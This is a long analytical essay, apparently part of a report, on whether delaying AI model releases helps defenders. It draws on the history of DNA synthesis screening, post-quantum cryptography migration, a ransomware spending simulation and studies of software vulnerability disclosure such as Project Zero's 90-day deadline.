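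Software is easier to repair in advance, because a programmer has to know about a flaw to fix it but doesn't have to see anyone exploit it. A private model can find the flaw first. How many flaws get fixed before the model's release depends on who can use it and how fast people can repair what it finds. Ee and Kraprayoon think AI currently speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Repairs need careful testing. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

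A low preparation rate does the most harm when the work is slow. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a phishing filter needs one month of work after the first samples arrive, and that replacing a hospital's old equipment takes 36 months. Even with p at zero, the exposed period for the filter lasts only a month. For the hospital, a five-month delay at p = 0.5 shortens the exposed period to 33.5 months, which still leaves it vulnerable for almost three years.

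Nobody can start on a vaccine against an unknown pathogen until the pathogen appears. If the vaccine takes 12 months from the first sample, people are exposed for all 12, however long the developer withheld the model. Toner's proposal for factories that can quickly increase production matters most in this case. If such factories, together with research done beforehand, cut the time to 4 months, people would be exposed for 8 fewer months. Protective equipment could reduce infections during the remaining 4.

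## Have mandates and deadlines produced defenses before attacks?

Almost everyone who wants defenses built in advance, including Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan, recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA. Unlike most of their proposals, this one has been in use since about 2001, when some companies began screening orders. There has been no known attack with synthesized DNA, so whatever protection screening provides came before any known attack. In a second case, cryptographers are replacing the codes that protect most internet traffic because a large enough quantum computer could break them, although nobody has built one yet.

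### What a seller checks and who pays

A biologist who needs a particular piece of DNA usually orders it from a company, which builds the molecule from the sequence of letters in the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers see DNA synthesis as the main point at which to stop misuse, because a dangerous design is only information until someone builds the molecule.

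During screening, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the company checks who the customer is. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order and may approve it, refuse it, or ask the customer to explain the work. The company can also report suspicious orders to the FBI.

At least two groups now give away software for screening DNA orders, but sellers still have to pay for experts' time to review false alarms, which is expensive. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, report that by 2020 this work had become a much larger share of the cost of an order, because DNA had become cheaper to make while expert time had not. A competitor that skips screening avoids this expense and can charge less.

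Companies that sell synthetic DNA nearly entered a race to the bottom on screening in 2009. Two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper system that compared orders with a preselected list and left out the human expert. Critics said it would catch less than the methods many companies already used, and its supporters withdrew it by September. In November both companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to have an expert review any order that matched a possible pathogen or toxin.

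### Warnings without an attack

| Date | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After September 2001 | Blue Heron Biotech, a DNA seller, tests software that checks orders against government lists of dangerous agents | The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters |
| Summer 2006 | Seven companies form a first consortium | Concern about misuse and badly drafted laws, soon after a newspaper exposed gaps in screening |
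| November 2009 | Five companies form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | A dispute over industry standards, with federal guidance on the way |
| October 2010 | The US government issues voluntary guidance | A 2006 report by its biosecurity advisory board |
| October 2023 | The government widens the guidance to more sellers, buyers and kinds of sequence | Advances in synthesis, including the construction of horsepox virus, published in 2018 |
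| 2024 | A new framework tells federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that screen | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders officials to revise or replace the framework | A new administration that wanted stronger enforcement |
| November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement | The 2025 order |

Only the first row includes a real attack, the anthrax letters, and they did not involve synthetic DNA. Blue Heron reacted to a related disaster elsewhere, as California voters did when they paid for levees after New Orleans flooded.

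Demonstrations did more. In 2002, scientists in New York State reported building working poliovirus from synthetic material, without using any live virus. One of them told the *New York Times* that he meant it as a warning about terrorists. Specialists weren't surprised, because other researchers had worked out the virus's genetic sequence and produced the virus from a DNA copy about 20 years earlier. But the experiment changed the policy debate. In 2006, the *Guardian* obtained a short fragment of smallpox DNA and reported that many sellers screened orders only sometimes or not at all. Epstein and colleagues think the industry probably took the story as a warning that its reputation would suffer if somebody used its products to do harm.

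These cases are strong evidence that people can act without an attack, but weaker evidence that they act before a capability circulates. The poliovirus researchers and the team that built horsepox virus both published their work, so anyone with enough skill and equipment could in principle have repeated it. A supporter of the objection could say that screening began because the knowledge was already public.

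The 2004 US law on smallpox is a better example of acting before circulation. Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission because synthesis, which everyone agreed was then very difficult, might one day become easier. The law also shows how a defense made in advance can go wrong. It covered any virus that shared at least 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime, and in 2006 the government's own advisory board recommended repealing the law.

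The 2024 framework is also unusual because concern about AI prompted it. Although no AI-designed pathogen had hurt anyone, Biden identified the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing risk in his order and told officials to have research funders require screening.

### How far voluntary screening got

The 2010 guidance was the first that any national government had published, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. It had no legal force, but in 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, found that compliance was widespread. By 2024, the large sellers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

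Companies commonly screen orders, but dangerous ones can still get through. In a test that MIT researchers ran with the FBI's approval and described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped material that the researchers thought good screening should have caught. The test was designed to find gaps, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes happen, but an attacker would look for gaps too. The screening software also needs updating, since a 2025 test found that some programs missed AI-designed versions of known toxins.

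So did anybody want this defense before there was an attack? The large companies evidently did, and their reasons are worth separating:

- They feared the publicity if somebody misused their DNA.
- Selling certain regulated sequences to the wrong customer could already put them on the wrong side of the law.
- They expected regulation and wanted to shape it. The founders of the 2006 consortium wanted sensible rules in place before anything bad happened.

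Contrary to the first step of the objection, these companies acted on losses they expected but had not yet suffered, including the cost of a badly written law. This suggests a government can raise the preparation rate somewhat just by making a mandate seem likely.

But the incentive stopped working well before every seller was checking. Small sellers had less reputation to protect and fewer staff to do the checking. Even the 2006 consortium eventually became inactive because it relied on volunteers. An attacker needs only one company that doesn't check, so the last sellers to join matter more than their market share suggests.

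Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set illustrative targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of sellers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the sellers that screen, a dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen seller would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which sellers didn't screen would succeed much more often, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and public statements to leave attackers unsure which sellers those are.

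The slow pace is the best evidence for the objection here. In 2007, a widely read policy report set out the option of requiring DNA companies to screen orders with approved software. The new American policy will do roughly this for federally funded buyers from October 2027, 20 years later. If someone in 2007 had made universal screening a condition for releasing an AI model, the model would still be unreleased. A developer with four to seven months before an open competitor catches up can't start and finish a defense like this while it delays release, so it can only benefit from work that others began long before.

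DNA screening clearly made some progress during two decades without an attack. Voluntary effort was enough for the easier cases, but the remaining companies are those for which screening is unprofitable. There is no obvious reason it would become more profitable for them after an AI model began to circulate, unless an attack led to a new law. A legislature can pass the same law before an attack.

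### The rules at the end of 2026

The history of current US policy on DNA screening shows that even a mandate with a deadline can achieve very little. The 2024 framework was due to bind federally funded researchers from 26 April 2025. Trump revoked the executive order behind it that January, before the standards agency NIST had produced the required technical specifications or the Department of Homeland Security had produced the tests. In May he ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. A stricter stage of the old framework was still scheduled for 13 October 2026, when sellers would have to start detecting sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not they resembled anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the guidance on how to do this had not appeared eleven days before that date.

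The replacement arrived on 5 November, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main provisions. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats and wants a wider mandate.) Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must not run any job the software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

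The policy puts the duty on the buyer, who has something to lose, which creates a market for sellers that screen. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that sellers with only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. It is also an executive policy, which the next president can change, and NIST will do its part only if it has the funding.

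Congress could cover the whole market with binding rules. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write them. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that a House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee. NTI hopes the two bills will be combined and enacted early in the next Congress.

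Many leading American DNA sellers already follow the standards in the Senate bill, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes, and major sellers have endorsed a rule for the entire market. A company that already pays for screening gains when its competitors have to pay too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large firms could use such rules to keep smaller ones out. The heads of leading AI companies also support a mandate, and Altman was among those behind a June open letter calling for one, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. A mandate costs AI companies little, since the burden falls mainly on the DNA sellers.

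Britain has had voluntary guidance for both sellers and users since October 2024. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go furthest, requiring every company that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. Member states would audit compliance, and fines could reach 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

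China has about a third of the world's DNA synthesis companies and no national screening policy, though its largest sellers belong to the international consortium. American rules apply to some Chinese companies, because any company that wants American customers has to comply. The United States makes 30 to 40% of the world's purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a mandate there could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, though an attacker could still use the other half.

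When a mandate has a fixed date, the work goes ahead at the same pace whether or not a dangerous model is in circulation, so the preparation rate p is about 1. Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights in April 2027 but waits until October. If the American policy starts on time, all six months of the delay count as preparation, because the model comes out when the rules are in force instead of half a year earlier. The delay helps only with purchases the policy covers, but for those purchases the objection fails.

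### Replacing codes before anyone can break them

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that nobody listening can work out. The usual methods depend on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve them quickly. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which should be hard for both kinds of computer.

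NIST asked for candidate methods in December 2016 and accepted 69 into the first round. Cryptographers then spent years trying to break them. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on a single processor core. On 13 August 2024 NIST published its first three standards. ML-KEM is for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures, which prove that a website or piece of software is genuine.

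Governments have set dates for the change. In a draft plan of November 2024, NIST proposed discouraging the most common old methods after 2030 and disallowing all the old methods after 2035. America's National Security Agency wants new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from January 2027. Britain's cyber security agency told organisations in March 2025 to plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Under the EU's roadmap, countries should begin by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030.

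Much of the web adopted post-quantum key agreement before any government deadline had arrived and before any quantum computer had broken a code in use. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, reported that this method protected nearly 2% of the connections it saw in March 2024. By the end of October 2025, it protected more than half of the human traffic through Cloudflare.

Post-quantum encryption is a stronger counterexample than DNA screening because the quantum computers it defends against don't exist yet. But defenders have an incentive to act early that is missing for most AI risks. A spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer is available, so for anyone with long-lived secrets the losses have already begun.

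The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to change the codes, and z the years until somebody can break the old ones. Some secrets will come out too early if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 25 years, the hospital needs 10 years to replace its systems, and the quantum computer arrives in 20. An eavesdropper can eventually read 15 years of records (x + y − z = 25 + 10 − 20) while they must still be private: those intercepted in the past five years and those sent over the next ten. The formula for the exposed period gives no exposure, because the hospital finishes replacing its systems 10 years before the computer arrives.

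Comparing key agreement with digital signatures gives a rough idea of how much this incentive contributes. Recording a signature now doesn't help an attacker, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. NIST published the signature standards on the same day as ML-KEM. Yet in October 2025, when more than half of Cloudflare's human traffic used post-quantum key agreement, no authority that browsers trust was issuing post-quantum certificates for websites.

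The recording of data can't explain the whole difference. ML-DSA signatures slow connections down because each takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older kind. Changing certificates also takes cooperation among browser makers, certificate authorities and millions of websites, whereas Google protected a great many connections in 2024 by changing a default in Chrome. Still, the comparison suggests that other advance defenses may not spread as quickly.

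In most misuse of AI, attackers can't record something now and exploit it later with a stronger model. The closest equivalent is long-lived equipment, such as a scanner that a hospital buys now and may still be using when much stronger hacking models circulate. But nobody suffers a loss on the day of the purchase, so the incentive to defend early is weaker.

The quantum threat was also unusually well defined. Thirty years before NIST's first post-quantum standards, Shor's algorithm showed cryptographers which mathematical problems to avoid, and they could test replacements with ordinary mathematics, without a quantum computer. This removes the objection's third premise, that defenders have no concrete threat to design against, and most of its second, that they lack data. People building phishing filters have no comparably exact description of next year's emails.

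### A compulsory minimum for everyone

A few companies could protect much of the web's traffic by changing their own software, but every hospital, bank and factory has to protect itself against ransomware. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, used a simulation to test whether a legal minimum for security spending would leave such organisations better off than letting each decide how much to spend.

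The model has 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers. The companies' starting wealth is distributed like the revenues of the world's 1,000 largest firms, and the gangs start about a thousand times poorer. A company's security is its chance of stopping an attack. It averages 28% at first and rises with spending, but each extra dollar helps less. The model assumes that spending 1% of wealth on security stops about 28% of attacks, 2% stops 52% and 5% stops 92%. Part of this protection wears off every round.

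In each round, a company buys security, buys insurance or does nothing, depending on which gives the smallest expected loss. Hastings and Sethumadhavan call this perfect play. Each gang then picks 100 companies at random and attacks those that look profitable to attack, if it can afford to. When an attack succeeds, the company pays the gang a ransom and pays to repair the damage. The simulation ends when either side has nothing left, or when 50 rounds pass without an attack. Hastings and Sethumadhavan ran it 100 times for each policy.

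| Compulsory spending per round | Average chance of stopping an attack | What happens to the attacks | What the companies have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls from 28% to nearly zero, then recovers too late | They continue for thousands of rounds | Nothing |
| 1% of wealth | Passes 70% only after about 600 rounds | They continue for about 700 rounds | Nothing, with most of the money spent on security |
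| 2% of wealth | Passes 70% within about 10 rounds | They soon stop | A sizeable share |

With no minimum, most companies find that neither security nor insurance is worth the price. The gangs use money taken from weakly protected companies to attack better-protected ones. A 2% minimum makes attacks expensive while the gangs are still poor, so the gangs never get started. Companies also spend less on security in total than with a 1% minimum. Making insurance compulsory has almost no effect.

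Hastings and Sethumadhavan add to the demand-pull account by modeling 5,000 firms that defend reactively, judging the danger from the share of firms hit in the previous round. Böhme and Moore showed that reacting can be right for a single firm. In the Hastings and Sethumadhavan model, firms that each do what is best for themselves can ruin one another, because a ransom paid by one finances the next attack, and no single firm can fix this by making better decisions.

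The 2% figure deserves much less confidence than this mechanism. Hastings and Sethumadhavan's *Errata Slip #1* corrects the formula for losses from an attack. Under the corrected formula, a successful attack would cost a company with $1 billion about $5 million, roughly $2 million in ransom and $3 million in repairs. The 2% minimum costs the same company $20 million every round, four times as much as one attack, and a company in the model can suffer at most one attack a round.

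This expensive policy wins partly because of when Hastings and Sethumadhavan end the simulation. Companies in the main simulation earn no income, and their spending stops when the simulation does, which happens once the gangs have stayed away for 50 rounds. A company that spends 2% of its remaining wealth in each of those rounds, and loses nothing else, keeps about 36% of its wealth. In reality, it would have to keep spending, because its protection would otherwise wear off and the gangs could return. Under the 1% policy, 700 rounds of payments alone would leave a company with less than 0.1% of its wealth.

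Hastings and Sethumadhavan also tried letting companies' wealth grow. With growth of 1% or more a round, companies got richer despite the ransoms, while their security fell to zero. The researchers declined to draw strong conclusions from that version. They don't claim that the main model is realistic, but they argue that it is useful for seeing how outcomes respond to changes. The main model leaves out attacks that spread from one company to another, and including them would strengthen the case for a minimum. It also treats all security spending as equally well spent, which favors a minimum.

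Ransomware is a familiar crime, so the simulation can't show whether a minimum would prepare anyone for a new one. If a 2% rule pays for backups and faster software updates, it should also help against an AI model's attacks, though it would do little against any that required a defense nobody had invented.

### Where the work got finished

In both historical cases, people had a good description of the danger long before anyone suffered from it. Screening companies had lists of pathogens and cryptographers had Shor's algorithm, so neither needed a sample of the attack. A small number of suppliers also did much of the work. The big DNA companies and a few internet companies could each protect huge numbers of people who did nothing themselves. Progress was slowest among small DNA sellers and in website certificates, where a few suppliers could not protect everyone else.

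Deadlines seem to have mattered less than one might expect. The large DNA companies screened without one, and browsers changed their key agreement years before any government would have required it. The American screening deadlines slipped repeatedly because the agencies hadn't done the work that sellers needed before they could comply. Deadlines are more useful for organisations that wouldn't otherwise act, provided that missing them carries a penalty and the standard is ready in time.

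Someone also has to be required to pay for the defense, unless it costs as little as changing a browser default. The 2026 screening policy requires federally funded institutions to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which can add the cost of screening to their prices. Software companies are in a similar position to the large DNA sellers because each can fix a flaw for all its customers, and a law could require them to do so by a certain date. Hospitals with old equipment are much harder to help, because thousands of them would have to act separately and a deadline wouldn't give them the money to buy new machines.

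## Does making a danger public help defenders more than attackers?

Governments set the deadlines for replacing old codes, but the deadlines for repairing software flaws usually come from the researchers who find the flaws and threaten to publish them. Defenders and attackers learn about a published flaw on the same day, and economists have measured how both respond. Their work is the best available evidence on whether making a danger public speeds up defense enough to justify helping attackers.

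A researcher who finds a flaw can publish it immediately, which security specialists call full disclosure. Users can then protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, but attackers learn of the flaw before any repair exists. If the finder tells nobody, users are protected only as long as no attacker finds the same flaw, and the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) doesn't know it needs repair. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes later.

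Vendors used to choose when a flaw was made public, but many finders now set the date themselves. Sophos' *Google’s Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak* lists deadlines of 45 days at US CERT (a government response team), 90 days at Project Zero (a Google group that looks for flaws in widely used products), and 120 days at the Zero Day Initiative.

### Do vendors repair published flaws faster?

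Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, compared how quickly vendors repaired flaws with and without publication. They used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and from the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which receives reports of flaws and passes them on to vendors. They estimated that publication raised the chance of a vendor releasing a repair on a given day, if it hadn't already, by 137%, and that immediate publication brought the repair forward by almost 29 days.

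The 137% rise is in the chance of a repair on any given day, so not every vendor will finish in less than half the time. Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a repair on any day while the flaw is private. Publication would raise this to 4.74%, and the time by which half of such flaws have a repair would fall from about five weeks to two. In terms of the preparation rate p, vendors that knew of a flaw privately worked at roughly 42% of their later pace (1 divided by 2.37), which is much slower but still far from zero.

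The journal version, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), puts the increase at nearly two and a half times and reports consistent results from a second, public dataset. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT hadn't handled, possibly because CERT had good contacts at the vendors and gave them useful analysis. A private report may therefore get more attention when it comes from somebody the vendor knows.

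The researchers shared their data, and a later reanalysis casts some doubt on their result. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) includes a simple plot in which published flaws went unfixed for longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests this is because finders report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, it concludes that privately reported flaws take 35% longer to fix, or 63% longer in a revised model, but both models fit the data poorly.

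But the numbers in the post seem to support the opposite conclusion. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means the repair comes sooner. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors are positive, which matches the original finding that those repairs come faster. The coefficient for private reporting is also positive. Unless the post describes that variable backwards, its average of 35% means vendors were more likely to repair privately reported flaws on any given day. For a flaw of average severity, the same model implies that private reports led to faster repairs in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003.

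The 137% figure is still the best published estimate, and it comes from a fuller study. But it shouldn't carry much weight by itself, because the people who found the flaws chose which ones to publish, and the result appears to depend heavily on how a study adjusts for those choices.

### How a deadline works before it arrives

These figures describe what vendors do after publication, but expecting publication also gives a vendor a reason to act sooner. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a planner acting for the public sets a protected period during which the flaw stays private, and the vendor, knowing when it ends, decides when to release a repair. Rushing is expensive for the vendor, which bears only part of its users' financial losses from delay, so it typically takes longer than is best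 for society.

As an invented example, suppose that finishing a repair in t days costs the vendor $3.24 million divided by t, so a 60-day repair costs $54,000 and a 180-day repair costs $18,000. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is private, because a few attackers find it anyway, and $9,000 a day if it is public and still unrepaired. The vendor has to compensate users for a tenth of their losses, and everyone installs the repair as soon as it comes out.

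| When the planner publishes | When the vendor finishes | Users' losses | Cost of the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 180 | $180,000 | $18,000 | $198,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $90,000 | $36,000 | $126,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $54,000 | $114,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | $300,000 | $54,000 | $354,000 |
| At once | Day 60 | $540,000 | $54,000 | $594,000 |

With a deadline of 90 or 60 days, the vendor finishes the repair exactly on time, so the flaw is never public without one. The planner's threat to publish therefore speeds up the repair without causing any damage. Arora, Telang and Xu likewise found that the planner should shorten the protected period to hurry the vendor, and that the repair sometimes comes out on the day of publication.

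A deadline can also be too short. This vendor won't finish before day 60 under any threat, because finishing sooner would cost it more than its share of users' losses. Publishing on day 30 therefore exposes users to a month of heavy attacks and costs nearly twice as much as never publishing. If the vendor bore none of its users' losses, no deadline would make it work faster.

### Ninety days in practice

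For more than a decade before Google created Project Zero in 2014, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for flaws. Many repairs took more than six months and some never came, according to a policy page that the team keeps up to date (Google Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero instead gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. By July 2025, vendors had repaired 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, counting a 14-day extension that Project Zero grants only if the vendor commits to releasing the repair within it. The team had published 95 flaws before users could get a repair.

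Vendors already received private reports, but according to Project Zero they became much faster at fixing flaws once the reports came with a publication date. This is good evidence that a credible publication date can prompt defensive work before the danger is public, which contradicts step 4 of the objection, that serious work starts only afterward. The objection is still right on an important point, because open-ended secrecy had worked badly.

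Some of that improvement may have other causes, since software companies generally became better at security during those years. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. Most of its reports also went to unusually capable companies, with Microsoft, Apple and Google receiving 64% of the 376 that Schoen (2022) counted for 2019 to 2021.

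The most impressive early figure is somewhat misleading because it counts only flaws that vendors had already fixed. In February 2015, Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 73 flaws that Project Zero had filed since the previous October, 95% of them by the deadline. That period lasted four and a half months, so a flaw that took six months to fix could not have been counted. The later totals are more reliable because they include flaws that vendors failed to fix.

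A deadline can lead vendors to rush out poor repairs. Project Zero became concerned that some were "papering over the cracks", according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. In 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days before publishing a flaw, even when a repair came early, to encourage thorough repairs and give users time to install them. Since 2021, if a vendor meets the deadline, it has published the flaw 30 days after the repair.

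Recent results are weaker than the long-run average. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists flaws reported from June 2025, and Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the 2026 reports as they stood on 3 November. For a fair comparison, the table leaves out 2026 reports that were less than 90 days old.

| | Reported June to December 2025 | Reported January to early August 2026 |
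|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 38 | 46 |
| Repaired within 90 days | 24 (63%) | 37 (80%) |
| Repaired within 104 days | 33 (87%) | 40 (87%) |
| Repaired later, or not yet | 5 | 6 |
| Median time to repair | About 76 days | About 70 days |

Vendors still meet the 90-day deadline for most flaws, but they now miss it about 13% of the time, compared with 3% over the decade to July 2025. Five of the six overdue fixes from 2026 are for Google's own products, Android and Pixel. The number of reports is also rising. Project Zero filed 107 in 2026 up to 3 November, 56 of them in the last ten weeks. It is too early to know whether vendors can keep meeting the deadline at that rate.

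Willis (2025) points out that a vendor's repair protects nobody until users install it, and that it often has to pass from one company to another first, for example from a chip maker to a phone maker. For about four-fifths of the flaws that vendors repaired in 2026, Project Zero didn't know when the first user's device was protected.

To shorten this chain, Project Zero now publishes a notice within about a week of privately reporting a flaw. The notice gives the vendor, product and deadline, but no technical details. Companies further down the chain can then ask for the repair and prepare to ship it. Project Zero argues that attackers learn almost nothing useful from the notice, because all complex software has flaws. The notice is only a weak demonstration, since outsiders have to trust the team's word, but it may be enough to start people working before the technical details circulate.

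### What attackers do with the news

Publication speeds up attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that finders had published immediately with attacks on flaws that finders had first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 firms, which watch a company's network for signs of attack. Attacks on the immediately published flaws tended to start sooner, spread faster and reach more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

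The attacks also ended sooner, according to the two researchers' summary for LSE. They reason that attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so publication must also have led companies to protect themselves earlier. They don't conclude that either policy is better. Full disclosure seems to have made attacks come earlier and spread them over more victims, while the total number of attacks stayed similar.

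Keeping a flaw private for longer delayed the attacks without reducing their number, which is close to what the objection predicts when the preparation rate is zero. But an alert records an attempt, which may fail. A vendor that gets a private report often has a repair ready on the day of publication, so the same number of attempts could do much less damage, though the alerts can't show how much less.

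Full disclosure sped up attacks most when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately attack when security staff are overloaded. This would be a serious concern if an open model let many people find flaws in the same month, because the model would both overload security staff and equip attackers.

Repairs can help attackers too. Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that when a vendor released a repair for a flaw nobody had published, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the repair reduced attacks. A likely explanation is that attackers study repairs to find the flaw. Project Zero says they do this quickly even when the vendor keeps the details private. Preparing quietly while a danger is still private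 therefore puts anyone who is slow to install updates at risk.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because some attackers already know the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012) reprints the abstract of Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras's study of zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before anyone has disclosed it. They searched records of when files appeared on 11 million computers and found malicious files that had used 18 flaws before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks.

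A typical zero-day attack lasted 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks using the flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000. So publication exposes long-running hidden attacks but also attracts many new attackers. The 100,000 figure is the maximum from a small group of flaws that attackers had already found useful, so it is weak evidence of what happens after an ordinary disclosure.

Nandkumar and colleagues found that attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until publication and fell rapidly afterwards. Both findings could be true if attacks jump at publication and then decline as users install patches. That would also fit Mitra and Ransbotham's data, in which attacks ended earlier.

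Attackers have become much faster since these studies. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* cites figures from the security company Mandiant for the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. In 2025 it was about minus 7 days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, about a week before disclosure.

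That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* cites a count by the security company VulnCheck, in which about 29% of the flaws exploited in 2025 had been used on or before the day they were published, up from 24% in 2024. Attackers were first seen using the other 71% after publication. Both sets of figures show attacks starting earlier, though both come from companies that sell security products.

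Attackers also appear to prepare before disclosure. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* describes 104 surges of suspicious traffic aimed at particular makers of network equipment. Of these, 68 came before the disclosure of a flaw in that maker's products, by a median of 11 days. GreyNoise says statistical tests ruled out coincidence. A surge doesn't prove that the attackers knew the specific flaw, but defenders could treat it as a warning.

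Publishing a flaw helps attackers less and defenders more if attackers already know about it. The trend therefore weakens the case for keeping flaws secret for long. It also leaves vendors less time to fix a flaw than a 90-day rule allows. Project Zero gives vendors only seven days when it knows that attackers are already using a flaw.

### A flaw has an owner and a repair

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that AI researchers should not assume the same about publishing AI research. The balance depends partly on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, and partly on whether adequate protection exists.

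An ordinary software flaw is easy to protect against. One company owns the code, a programmer can usually correct it, and an update can deliver the correction to millions of people. The company also knows when the flaw is fixed. Publishing the flaw gives the company a specific problem to fix and lets everyone see whether it has done so.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for a fix. If the model is good at hacking, it may find different flaws in thousands of products, and the products' owners won't learn from its publication which flaws to repair. If it writes convincing phishing emails, the weakness is in people's email habits. A hospital, its software supplier, the police and the email company could each reasonably think that someone else should act first.

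We can also treat the model itself as flawed, for example when a simple trick makes it help with an attack it should refuse. The model has an owner who can repair it, but the repair may achieve little. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that openness has helped defenders of ordinary software more than attackers, but that the balance will probably shift toward attackers as models improve. Flaws in models take a lot of time and money to study, and the fixes are often hard to apply. Users may not want the fixes either. A bank's customers want the repaired version of its app, but nobody has to use the safer version of a model, and a criminal whom the repair is meant to stop has good reason to keep the old one.

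Publishing weights also gives an attacker more than publishing a flaw does. Project Zero defends its deadline partly by arguing that its reports have little short-term effect on what attackers can do. A report usually covers only one of the several flaws an attacker must combine, and turning it into a reliable attack takes much skilled work. Attackers able to do that work could usually find another flaw instead. A sufficiently capable open model would do much of this work for people who lack the skill. It could also make flaw reports more dangerous by making them easier to turn into attacks.

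Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers would have learned anyway, and the answer is also different for AI models. A criminal group can find the same flaw as a researcher, but it can't train a leading AI model. It has to wait until a developer publishes one or someone steals one. Withholding a model is therefore more effective than keeping a flaw secret, as long as every capable developer withholds. That may be only four to seven months, given how far open models currently lag in hacking.

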